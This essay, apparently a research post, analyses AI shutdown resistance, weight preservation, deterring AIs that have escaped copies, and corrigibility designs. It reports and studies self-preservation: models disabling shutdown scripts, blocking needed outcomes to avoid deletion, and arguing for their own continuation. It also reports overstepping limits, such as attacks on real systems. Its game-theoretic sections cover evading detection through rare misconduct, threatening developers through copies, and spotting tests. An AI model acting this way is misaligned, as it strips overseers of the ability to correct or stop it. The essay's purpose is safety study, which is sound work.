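Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were unclear. It told three models that the shutdown took priority and that they should comply by continuing to request the next problem. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared. Resistance also stayed at zero when the team told the models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

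A participant in a project sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated both experiments on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, compared with 23% in Palisade's much larger sample. It never resisted with instructions modelled on DeepMind's.

Palisade thinks unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. It favors the explanation, quoted by Live Science, that during training "some models learn to prioritize completing 'tasks' over carefully following instructions". That seems the best reading of the evidence, because training rewards models for finishing tasks, and presumably few of those tasks included a legitimate order to stop halfway.

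These findings fit the idea that AIs preserve themselves for instrumental reasons, although some people took them to refute it. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish a quiz is doing what Omohundro's chess robot does. The findings are evidence against a separate wish to survive, and they show that a clear order usually outweighed the instrumental reason in these models. The experiments didn't test whether the same would hold for a model with a strong goal from its training, rather than a quiz from its user.

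### Later tests on newer models

Newer models mostly stop when an authorised person asks them to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, in 63,000 cases. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of real and simulated programming work, then let the model decide what to do next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

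On the three sets of recordings, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. When the researchers removed the signature check, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Much of the increase may have been reasonable caution, because an agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely resisted genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones the researchers had hidden in files.

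The models again stated reasons that concerned the task. Apart from doubts about the request, they most often said that the task came first or that it was nearly finished. After a warning that its computing budget was running out, the Chinese model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Models were least likely to resist when they were told in the request that the team had cancelled the task, which left them nothing to finish.

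*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style jobs in which breaking a rule offered a shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. The models broke the rules in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Adding an existential threat to a high-stakes version of the jobs lowered the rate by half a percentage point. In a separate comparison, blocking the permitted way to finish the job had a much larger effect, raising the rate from about 2% to 18%.

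The closest thing to a test of r points the other way, at least in part. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues varied what an agent would lose by doing what the user needed. It would either be permanently deleted or enter a restricted mode in which it kept its configuration and data. Agents blocked the outcome the user needed in 24% of episodes when they faced deletion and 12% when they faced the restricted mode.

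| | Permanent deletion | Restriction, data kept |
|---|---|---|
| Agent blocked the needed outcome | 24% | 12% |
| Agent resisted and cited its own fate | 10% | 3% |
| Agent resisted and cited the task | 12% | 12% |

The milder fate removed most of the resistance that agents explained by their own fate and none of the resistance they explained by the task. This is almost exactly the difference one would expect between an AI that values existing and one that values an outcome. Stated reasons can be false, but here they changed along with the behaviour. The effect varied a lot between models, however, cutting the blocking rate by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and barely changing it for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

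But a restricted agent is still running and an archived one is not, so the comparison probably overstates what storage would achieve. Hao and Ho's shutdown questions probably have the same problem, because the identical copy in them was already running elsewhere. None of these experiments tested a model that had been told its developer would store its weights and might run them again, though that condition would be easy to add.

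Zhang and colleagues found that making the work less likely to fail without the agent reduced task-related resistance from 12% of episodes to about 6%. This worked better than giving the agent a milder fate. A developer that wants its agents to shut down without resisting might do better to arrange a handover of their work than to promise to keep their weights.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

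In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does.

Safety was one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping copies of retired models. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and turned to seriously misaligned behaviour when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less worrying if it can be reversed. Its other reasons are that some users are attached to old models, that old models are useful for research, and that models might have interests that matter morally.

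Claude Opus 4 objected most strongly when its replacement did not share its values. Storing a copy of the old model does not address this concern about the outcome, because the replacement still takes over.

The promise also doesn't cover training snapshots or experimental models that see little use, which are among the most likely to have strange goals, and it doesn't oblige Anthropic to run a stored model again. Before retiring a model, the company interviews it and records its preferences about future models, but doesn't commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement.

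Anthropic has since added exceptions to the policy and also extended it. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, Anthropic allows exceptions to preservation in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete, but says it will try to preserve the weights even beyond the company's lifetime. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under the policy, on 5 January 2026. The company went well beyond storing Opus 3 by keeping it available to paying subscribers afterwards. For other old models, Anthropic says on its *Model deprecations* page only that it hopes to make them public again at some point.

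A promise affects an AI's choices only if the AI knows about it and believes it. Later Claude models will probably learn of Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights from their training data, but they have no way to check whether the weights are still stored. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, which would at least give newer ones a track record. Running each old model for an hour a month would cost very little compared with serving it to millions of users.

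### Storage as part of a deal

Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman suggested in 2022 that developers store advanced AI systems so that people could revive them later and make up for any wrongs done to them. Lukas Finnveden, Buck Shlegeris and others have since proposed making deals with AIs that have goals in conflict with ours but are too weak to take over. For example, an AI might reveal its misalignment or do useful safety work, and people would reward it once they could do so safely.

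A reward for accepting shutdown adds a term to the earlier condition. If the AI forfeits a payment worth D by resisting, it resists only when q(1 − r)V > c + D. Suppose the AI from the first example thinks revival would secure just 30% of the value. Resisting then gains it 21, or 11 after subtracting c = 10, so it accepts shutdown for any payment worth more than 11. If it thinks people are only 50% likely to pay, they have to offer more than 22. If resistance has a 90% chance of success, the payment has to exceed 53 even when the AI is certain it will be paid.

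Payment can weaken an AI's motive to resist shutdown when a stored copy can't, because the money can go towards the outcome the AI cares about. An AI that wants more research on a disease could accept shutdown in return for a donation. But nobody should offer an AI help with a harmful goal. An AI whose goal has no natural limit, such as gaining as much power as possible, might also find any affordable offer too small.

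The harder problem is trust, since an AI that is switched off can't complain if people break their word. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by humans, which might help. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. But they designed it to hold working AIs accountable for harm, and an archived AI couldn't run one. A human trustee, or another AI with the same goals, would have to hold the payment on the archived AI's behalf. Using another AI would mean giving money to one whose goals people already distrust.

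A developer could also keep the weights of models that accept shutdown and delete the weights of those that resist. In the original example, the AI would then accept shutdown once r reached 20%, instead of 67%. But the developer would be relying on a threat as well as a promise, and carrying out the threat would mean deleting the weights of a model that investigators might want to study.

### Guarding the archives

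Keeping a two-terabyte file costs around $500 a year at ordinary cloud prices, and less offline. Guarding it costs more, because the risk of theft adds up over the years. If each vault has a 1% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft over 20 years is about 18% with one vault, and about 33% if a second is added to protect against fire and disk failure. A thief who got in might take every retired model at once.

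An archived model is much easier to protect than one in service. It doesn't have to answer users or be copied to hundreds of servers, so a developer can encrypt it, keep it off every network and divide the key among several people. Most of the isolation that RAND recommends for its top security levels is hard to combine with a heavily used product but easy to apply to an archive. These measures would make revival slower, but the delay matters little.

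An archive also makes it easier for people to decide to shut a model down. If an alarm might be false, a company that can restore the model a week later will hesitate less than one that would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars retraining it. In an emergency, that could matter more than any effect on the AI's motives.

The case for storage is weakest for a model that has already proved dangerous. A thief could do the most harm with its stored copy, and a promise of storage probably wouldn't satisfy its goals. Deleting that copy would remove the risk of theft from the archive. But later models may learn of the deletion, and any that suspect their own goals are unacceptable would then expect to be deleted too.

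## Whether a threat of shutdown can deter an AI that has copies

A developer that deletes a dangerous model might want later models to know about it, because the prospect of being deleted too could deter them from misbehaving. Escaped copies can weaken this threat even before anyone tries to shut a model down.

### Stopping an AI and threatening it

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force overpowers its target, so it works on weeds and floods as well as armies. Coercion gives someone a reason to comply by threatening to hurt them. Jail can be used for either purpose: it keeps criminals off the streets by holding many of them, but it succeeds as a deterrent when few people have to go there.

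When shutdown is used for prevention, it works by brute force. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, the agents stopped, whatever they had expected to happen. A threat of shutdown, by contrast, works only through an AI's goals and beliefs. Schelling observed that a threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". For the same reason, a threat of shutdown would not work against a model that pursues no goals or doesn't know about the threat.

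Shutdown can fail as prevention but still work as a deterrent, or the reverse. Suppose that a copy of a model has escaped, and that an instance still on the developer's servers has an indexical goal, one that only this instance can fulfil. Switching off the instance does not stop the copy. But the instance could not fulfil its goal if it were switched off, so the threat of shutdown may still deter it from misbehaving. By contrast, a model with no copies and no stake in its own future would be easy to stop, but the threat of shutdown could not deter it.

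### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. The same calculation applies to an AI with goals, whether or not it feels anything like fear. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing to run, G its gain from misconduct, p the chance that the developer catches it and shuts it down, and s the share of V that escaped copies would still secure. An AI that behaves keeps V. One that misbehaves gains G but loses (1 − s)V with probability p. The threat therefore works when:

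p(1 − s)V > G

Suppose an AI would gain 30 by misbehaving (G = 30), but would face an 80% chance of shutdown (p = 0.8) and lose 100 in value if shut down (V = 100). Without copies, its expected loss is 80, so it behaves. If escaped copies would secure 70% of that value, the expected loss falls to 24, which is less than the gain, so the threat fails.

The table shows how high p must be before the threat works, with V still at 100.

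| Share that escaped copies would secure | Gain of 10 | Gain of 30 | Gain of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 30% | 14% | 43% | 86% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | Never works |
| 70% | 33% | Never works | Never works |
| 90% | Never works | Never works | Never works |

Economists often conclude from Becker's model that the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine a very harsh penalty with a small chance of conviction. A developer can't do this with shutdown, because the AI loses at most (1 − s)V when it is shut down. Once copies reduce that maximum loss below G, the threat of shutdown won't deter the AI even if detection is certain.

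For a purely indexical goal, s stays at zero however many copies escape. For a shared goal, s depends on what the copies could do. One copy on rented hardware could finish a small, well-defined task almost as well as the original, so s might be close to 1. The same copy would add little to a project that takes thousands of instances, so the threat of shutdown would deter the AI almost as much as if the copy didn't exist.

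Deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of s, so an AI that wrongly believes a copy got out is as hard to deter as one that is right. Archived copies don't count towards s, because the developer decides whether they ever run.

Here p is the chance that the developer completes four steps: noticing the misconduct, tracing it to the right model, deciding to act, and switching off the right instances. If each step has a 90% chance of success, p is only about 66%.

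### Sparing an AI that behaves

A threat also has to offer a way out. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, gives the example "One more step and I shoot". This deters people only if they believe that nobody will shoot them if they stop. If b is the chance that the developer shuts the AI down even though it behaved, the condition becomes:

(p − b)(1 − s)V > G

In the example without copies, the threat stops working once b reaches 50%. Developers routinely retire models that have done nothing wrong, so a model close to retirement may have little to lose.

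Schelling warned that an enemy that expects an attack whatever it does has more reason to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI. In its simplified model, a misaligned agent that faces a given chance of shutdown will almost always do best, at some point, by confronting humans to remove that chance. To deter such an agent, a developer has to make shutdown depend on the agent's conduct, and the agent has to believe that it does.

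After an escape, a developer would want the AI to behave well and to reveal where its copies are. Schelling calls the second kind of demand "compellence" and considers it harder than deterrence, because it needs a deadline and a believable promise about what happens after the other side complies.

Suppose an AI would get 100 points of value from running freely, and its copies would secure 70 of those points. If it says nothing about the copies and the developer shuts it down, it keeps the 70. If it reveals them, the developer erases them and then either lets it run freely as promised, which gives it 100, or shuts it down anyway, which leaves it with nothing. It should reveal the copies only if it thinks the developer is more than 70% likely to keep the promise. Few developers would let such an AI run freely, and the AI could work that out.

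### Deterring an AI without provoking it

Anything that reduces what an AI loses by being shut down weakens both the threat and the AI's motive to resist. Call this loss L, which is (1 − s)V if only escaped copies matter. The threat deters misconduct when pL is greater than G. The AI resists shutdown when qL is greater than c, where q is the chance that resistance works and c is what the AI loses by resisting. To deter misconduct without provoking resistance, a developer therefore needs L to be between G/p and c/q.

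With the numbers used so far, L has to be above 37.5 for the threat to work. If resistance has a 30% chance of success and lowers the AI's payoff by 10, L also has to be below 33.3, so no value works. If better security cuts the chance of successful resistance to 10%, any value between 37.5 and 100 works. The threat is therefore safest to use against an AI that the developer could probably stop by force anyway.

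An escaped copy lowers L whether or not the AI behaves. An archived copy is more useful to the developer, who can keep it if the model behaves and delete it if the model doesn't. If the AI expects revival to secure 80% of V, it loses only 20 by being retired, too little to make resistance worthwhile. It could lose the full 100 by misbehaving, which is enough to deter it. But a model that misbehaves anyway, and then learns it has been caught, has a strong reason to resist.

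One way to make a threat stronger is to build AIs that care more about what happens to them. But in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt warns that agents designed to value their own freedom might resist shutdown, which would weaken one of the main ways of preventing harm.

### Whether the developer would carry out the threat

The political scientist Slantchev notes that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. Withdrawing a successful model is rarely in its developer's interest, and Kolt points out that withdrawing it could cause large economic losses where people rely on AI agents for important work.

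The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company at most $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so the company running it might lose more revenue by obeying the order than it would pay in fines.

An AI that knows this may expect the developer to choose something milder, such as retraining. The prospect of retraining could still deter an AI that cares about an outcome, because the retrained model might no longer work towards it, but it would do less to deter an AI that only wants to keep running.

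Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights except in extreme cases, which makes it harder to threaten a model with deletion. It can still threaten to stop running the model. For an AI that wants to achieve something, that is most of the threat, because stored weights can't act. If Anthropic used the exceptions freely, later models might doubt its assurances that it will spare those that behave well.

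Schelling's remedy for a doubtful threat is to give up the option of backing down, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. A developer could give an outside body the power to withdraw its models, or publicly commit to withdrawing any model it catches sabotaging safety research. The US order of June 2026 showed that a government can bring about a worldwide withdrawal. But a rule without exceptions would also apply to false alarms, so anyone who could fake the evidence, including a rival AI, could get a model withdrawn.

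An AI with escaped copies could also threaten its developer. Schelling retells a Joseph Conrad novel in which the London police leave a bomb-maker alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. An AI might similarly claim that its copies will publish stolen data if the developer shuts it down. The developer would have trouble checking whether the copies exist, and if it gave in, other AIs could learn that the tactic works.

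### Copies that choose alike

Copying can also help the developer, because instances with the same weights and similar instructions will often respond to the same opportunity in the same way. A developer that catches one instance sabotaging an experiment has good reason to suspect the others and can withdraw them all.

If a developer would shut down every instance of a model after catching one misbehaving, misconduct is riskier for a model that runs in large numbers. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of catching any one offender, independently of the others. It then has about a 10% chance of catching at least one of 10 offenders, a 63% chance with 100 and a 95% chance with 300. If 300 instances share a goal and all misbehave, they should expect the developer to shut down the whole fleet, even though each would probably have escaped notice alone.

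A clever model could lower its risk of being caught by misbehaving rarely. If each of 1,000 instances misbehaves with a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, but only about a 1% chance that the developer catches any. Misbehaving this rarely could be enough to copy out the weights once, but not to sabotage a research programme through hundreds of small acts.

Withdrawing every instance also means that the developer may shut down an instance for something another one did. Behaving well is then less sure to keep an instance running, which matters most to an instance with an indexical goal. If such an instance treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do, as evidential decision theory recommends, choosing to behave well makes it more confident that they will too. If it considers only what its choice causes, as causal decision theory recommends,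 it takes their conduct as given and may see no point in behaving well if it expects them not to.

Punishing only the offender doesn't work well when copies share a goal. If the twins in Arbel and colleagues' example share their goals, one would happily confess to the other's crimes, or give her sister all her property before a court could seize it. Similarly, an instance due for retirement could take the blame for a copy with years of work ahead of it. Arbel and colleagues propose punishing both twins, but a developer can punish only the copies it can reach.

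Developers can also test a threat in advance. Schelling argued that to coerce an adversary, one has to know what he values and what scares him. A government can only guess this about a foreign leader, but a developer can make the same threat to 1,000 copies of a model and count how many misbehave. The count is a good guide to how the model would respond to a real threat only if the copies can't tell that they are in a test.

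### An AI that can't tell whether it is in a test

An AI that can't tell a test from real use may have another reason to behave. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a safe base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him. The duplicate is in a replica of the base, has the same experiences, and is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders.

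Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to a duplicate, but he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga argues that he should consider both possibilities equally likely and therefore surrender.

The argument for even odds uses a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss the coin and duplicate him, however it lands. In a variation, they let only Al wake up if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance.

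In the case where both wake up, there are four possibilities, since the coin landed heads or tails and the person is Al or the duplicate. If Al learned that he was Al, he should still give heads a 10% chance, because the researchers made the duplicate either way. If he learned instead that the truth was either "heads, and I am Al" or "tails, and I am the duplicate", he would know just what the person who wakes in the variation knows, so he should again give heads 10%. Both 10% figures can be right only if "tails, and I am Al" is exactly as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". Those two possibilities then have a 45% chance each and the two heads possibilities have 5% each, so Al should be 50% confident that he is Al.

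Elga's principle applies only to duplicates that exist in the same world and have indistinguishable experiences. It does not require anyone to take seriously the mere possibility of being a brain in a vat. A developer that wants to deter an AI by making it unsure whether it is being tested therefore has to run many realistic tests.

Let t be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a test. Suppose that the developer always catches misconduct in a test and punishes it as it would real misconduct, and that the AI gains nothing from misconduct in a test. The threat then works when:

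[t + (1 − t)p](1 − s)V > (1 − t)G

In the earlier example with s = 0.7, the threat failed because the AI expected to lose 24 and gain 30. With the same numbers, the threat works once t is above one-sixth. At t = 0.2, for example, the AI expects to lose 25.2 and gain 24.

The formula assumes that an instance in a test has as much to lose as one in real use. That is plausible for a shared goal, because a bad result could lead the developer to withdraw the model everywhere. It is less plausible for an indexical goal, because the developer will switch off the test instance afterwards however it behaves. The Philosophy Defense Force avoids this problem by promising to treat the duplicate well if he surrenders.

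In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson objects that Elga confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player has good reason to give every number the same precise chance, but nobody can give a precise chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Al's question about who he is resembles the second case. When Al wakes up in the variation, he knows that the coin landed heads only if he is Al, so his uncertainty about who he is might make him uncertain about the coin too. The right level of confidence might then be a range, such as 20% to 80%, or even 0% to 100%.

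Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that Elga's reasoning is circular. In their view, his claim about the variation holds only if one already accepts that the two possibilities are equally likely.

These objections matter less for deterrence, which doesn't require even odds. In the example, an AI is deterred if it thinks the chance that it is in a test is more than one in six. An AI that puts the chance somewhere between 20% and 80% would therefore be deterred. If its range is 0% to 100%, its behaviour would depend on how cautious it is about odds it can't estimate.

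A more practical problem is that doubt about whether a situation is real can make an AI behave worse. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models attacked real systems after reasoning in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. An AI that thinks misconduct in a test has no consequences may take more risks when it suspects it is being tested. Doubt deters misconduct only if the AI expects the developer to act on misconduct found in tests.

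Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion because both sides can duplicate Dr. Evil. He could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all with his experiences, and arranging for them to be tortured if they surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and he could respond with millions. A developer would have a big advantage in such a race because it would probably have far more computing power than an escaped AI.

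*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version of the same idea. It would give AIs a worldview in which they may be in a simulation, where an overseer sees everything they do and may end the whole run if they harm humanity. Shutting down one AI wouldn't end the run, so this belief would give that AI no reason to resist its own shutdown. But the less an AI believes the story, the less the threat deters it, and an AI that rejects the story isn't deterred at all. An AI would have much better grounds to doubt that its situation is real if its developer actually ran tests.

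### Taking resources instead

Arbel and colleagues propose threatening an AI's resources instead of its existence. They argue that an AI needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, so the law can influence it by taking them away. Under their plan, AIs would hold assets through AI-run A-corps, and a court could seize those assets if the AIs broke the law. Arbel and colleagues also built an online simulation to show that language models respond to such incentives. Readers can change the legal payoffs and watch the models adapt.

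The main advantage of seizing assets is that it can hurt an AI that has copies. An AI whose copies share its goal may not mind if one instance stops, but it loses something if none of them can spend the money. In the example where shutdown fails to deter because the AI's expected loss is 24 and deterrence requires more than 30, seizing assets worth another 10 to the AI would raise that loss to 32.

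Courts can also match a fine to the offence. If shutdown is the penalty for every offence, an AI that has already committed a serious one faces no further penalty for committing a worse one.

The plan would also make escaped copies less useful to the AI. Arbel and colleagues compare weights without resources to "DNA in a test tube". A copy outside any A-corp would be "unbanked", and companies that rent out computing power would have good reason to prefer customers they can sue. A copy inside the A-corp would have to share the original's budget. These limits all lower s in the deterrence condition.

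Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies to adopt the system by choice, because some sellers would be happy to deal with anonymous AIs and others would prefer not to ask for credentials. They want laws that require AIs to show credentials from a public registry, require businesses to check them, and penalize businesses that don't. Countries would eventually have to coordinate, since a copy could rent its computing power abroad.

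Even with those laws, a copy could operate outside the system by paying for computing with money from fraud or by running on hacked machines.

The A-corp's human owners could also take its money for themselves, which would leave the AI with nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let their AIs spend some of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. But Kolt warns that agents that value their own money could have dangerous conflicts of interest with the people they work for.

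A court also can't seize more than the A-corp owns, so the threat is weakest when an AI expects to gain far more than that, for example by taking control of a government. Arbel and colleagues reply that AIs with a lawful way to build up resources would have less to gain from going rogue, and that other A-corps would help stop one that did. That might be enough to deter an AI with modest ambitions. They also promise to address catastrophic harms an AI could cause in a single act, but they never do so in their replies to objections. A fine would come too late to prevent those harms, so people would still need a way to stop the AI by force.

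## Whether an AI can be built to accept shutdown in all its copies

If developers could build an AI that accepts shutdown and never leaves behind a copy that doesn't, they wouldn't need to forcibly shut down every copy or find a threat that matters to the AI. Most research on this uses mathematical models of simple agents, so it is more useful for finding flaws in a design than for predicting what today's language models will do.

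### What corrigibility requires

The usual starting point is *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible AI lets people change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, the AI repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves people's ability to shut it down as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

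The paper then narrows the problem to an agent with a shutdown button, and sets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

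A subagent is a process that an agent starts to do part of its work, and a successor takes over from the agent. A copy can be either, so copying falls under the fourth requirement.

Suppose an agent's goal is to sell a company's stock, and it starts a copy of itself on a rented server to sell faster. The operators notice that the agent is cheating customers and press its shutdown button. The agent stops immediately, but the copy has no button and keeps cheating customers. The agent would pass any test that checked only whether it stops when told to.

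### Indifference to the button

A simple design gives the agent its normal score if nobody presses its shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. If the reward is too small, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful.

Utility indifference, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score either way:

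score if pressed = shutdown score + (expected normal score if not pressed − expected shutdown score if pressed)

The agent then behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It won't give up anything to influence the operators or to make its copies stoppable. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will accept any gain in its normal score, however small, even if doing so makes a proper shutdown impossible.

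Causal indifference, a variant that Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent prepare both for someone pressing the shutdown button and for nobody pressing it. The agent judges an action by adding up how well it would turn out in each case, and ignores any effect the action has on whether someone presses the button.

The table applies the three rules to the sales agent, with invented numbers. The shutdown score is 0 if all selling stops and −1,000 if a copy keeps selling.

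| Action | Normal score if not pressed | Shutdown score if pressed | Chance of a press | Simple design | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 100 | 0 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Talk the operators out of pressing | 99 | 0 | 1% | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Launch a copy with no button | 101 | −1,000 | 50% | −450 | 101 | −899 |

The agent manipulates the operators under the simple design. It launches the copy under utility indifference, because the adjustment of 1,101 cancels the penalty and leaves the agent one point better off. It works alone only under causal indifference.

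*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) confirms that causally indifferent agents avoid building subagents that won't shut down, provided they have some way to remain obedient. But such agents have no reason to keep people properly informed, and operators who don't know about the cheating won't press the button. The result in the table also depends on someone writing a shutdown score that counts the copy as a failure.

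### Defining shutdown to include copies

One way to close the loophole is to define shutdown as complete only when the agent and any subagents have stopped. Carey and Everitt use this definition and treat the agent's decision to obey as separate from the shutdown itself. An agent that launches an unstoppable copy and then obeys its own shutdown button therefore counts as disobedient.

Their standard, "shutdown instructability", has three conditions. First, the agent and its subagents always stop on request. Second, the human always requests a stop when continuing would be worse than stopping, so the agent must not hide what the human needs to know. Third, stopping must not leave people worse off than a neutral baseline, which prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions does the human no harm on average.

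This is a good definition, but it doesn't give developers a practical way to build an agent that meets it. The one method in the paper that reliably produces such an agent requires knowing what the human values. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, a developer who could write those values down could build an agent to pursue them, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tried to build the protection into the agent's score. His simulated agent runs a car factory and prefers to make petrol cars until people press a button to stop their production. It can also build a second assembly line, run either by a subagent that obeys a stop signal or by one that doesn't, at the same cost.

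With a form of utility indifference alone, the agent had no incentive to build subagents that could be stopped rather than ones that couldn't. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which the agent could no longer do reasonably well after its stop button was pressed, and the agent chose the stoppable type. But the penalty depended on a score that counted only finished cars, so the agent would have no incentive to give a stop function to a subagent that made only petrol engines.

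To cover such cases, Holtman assumes that an advanced agent will usually have an incentive to keep control of its subagents because it can't predict what it will need them for later. That is plausible, but an agent's control over its subagents doesn't guarantee that people can stop them. In his simulation, the main agent passes on the stop signal after someone presses the button. If the operators cut the main agent's power first, or the connection fails, the subagent never receives the signal.

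It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its copies stoppable. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to put this above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. An agent unwilling to sacrifice anything for it would launch a copy that can't be stopped if doing so earned even one extra point toward its goal.

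### Uncertainty about what people want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which an agent has a reason to defer to a person because it wants to help them but isn't sure what they want. Suppose the agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). Waiting is worth 6 on average if the person switches the agent off whenever the plan is bad.

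The same reasoning applies to copies. A copy that ignored the switch would carry out the plan whether it was good or bad, so launching one is worth only 2. The agent therefore does better if the person can stop its copies too, even if no one adds a rule about copies.

This approach works only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses the sign of part of its reward. In half of those cases, the error makes the agent sure that a very harmful action is good, so it ignores the instruction to shut down and the human loses 50 points. Since this happens 5% of the time and the human can never gain more than 2 points, the human loses points on average by using the agent.

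When the agent was forced to obey the button, the human gained from the game again, by an average of 0.9. But the faulty agent avoided situations in which the button worked when it could, and the human again lost on average. Carey counts this as a failure of the subagent requirement as well. Handing the work to a copy without a button would be one way for an agent to avoid those situations.

Carey's objection is especially serious for a last resort, because people need a shutdown button most when the AI's goals or beliefs are wrong in a way nobody foresaw. An agent that defers only while its beliefs about what people want are roughly right may stop deferring in those cases.

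*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a similar game, in which the human sends the robot both a shutdown command and their preferences about its actions. One condition is that the human's preferences about ordinary actions be independent of their preferences about shutdown. Copying makes this condition hard to satisfy, because someone who wants the robot off will mind it launching a copy far more than someone who wants it to keep working would.

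### Agents that don't care how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer earning $20 in a day to earning $10 in a day, but it would have no preference between running for a day and running for a week. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it will act roughly as if it couldn't affect when it gets shut down. It would still work hard, much as people who can't change how long they will live still work hard.

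This removes the agent's reason to try to run for longer, but does not by itself remove its reason to launch a copy. Suppose an agent would earn 10 if it ran for one day and 100 if it ran for ten, and that a copy would add 5 in either case by continuing to work after the agent stopped. The agent does better with the copy however long it runs, so it launches one. A developer could instead measure the length of a run until the last copy stops. The agent might still launch copies for the extra labour, but it would have no reason to make them hard to shut down, or to put any effort into making sure they can be shut down.

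There is some evidence that this kind of training works on small problems. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained agents to choose at random between runs of different lengths and to do as well as possible within each. In situations unlike their training, these agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down.

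Thorstad objects that the training can make agents much less useful. In one simple game, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button to add three more, which would let it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent extends the run, while the trained agent does so only about half the time. The trained agent would be no more likely to extend the run if the extra steps led to a thousand coins. A company might not accept that loss in a product, although the developer intended the training to make the agent indifferent to a longer run.

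In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further and suggest building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. The developer makes shutdown hard to reach and offers it as a reward for useful work. A developer worried about hacking, for instance, could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An AI that learned to hack would then open the safe and switch itself off, which would also warn the developer.

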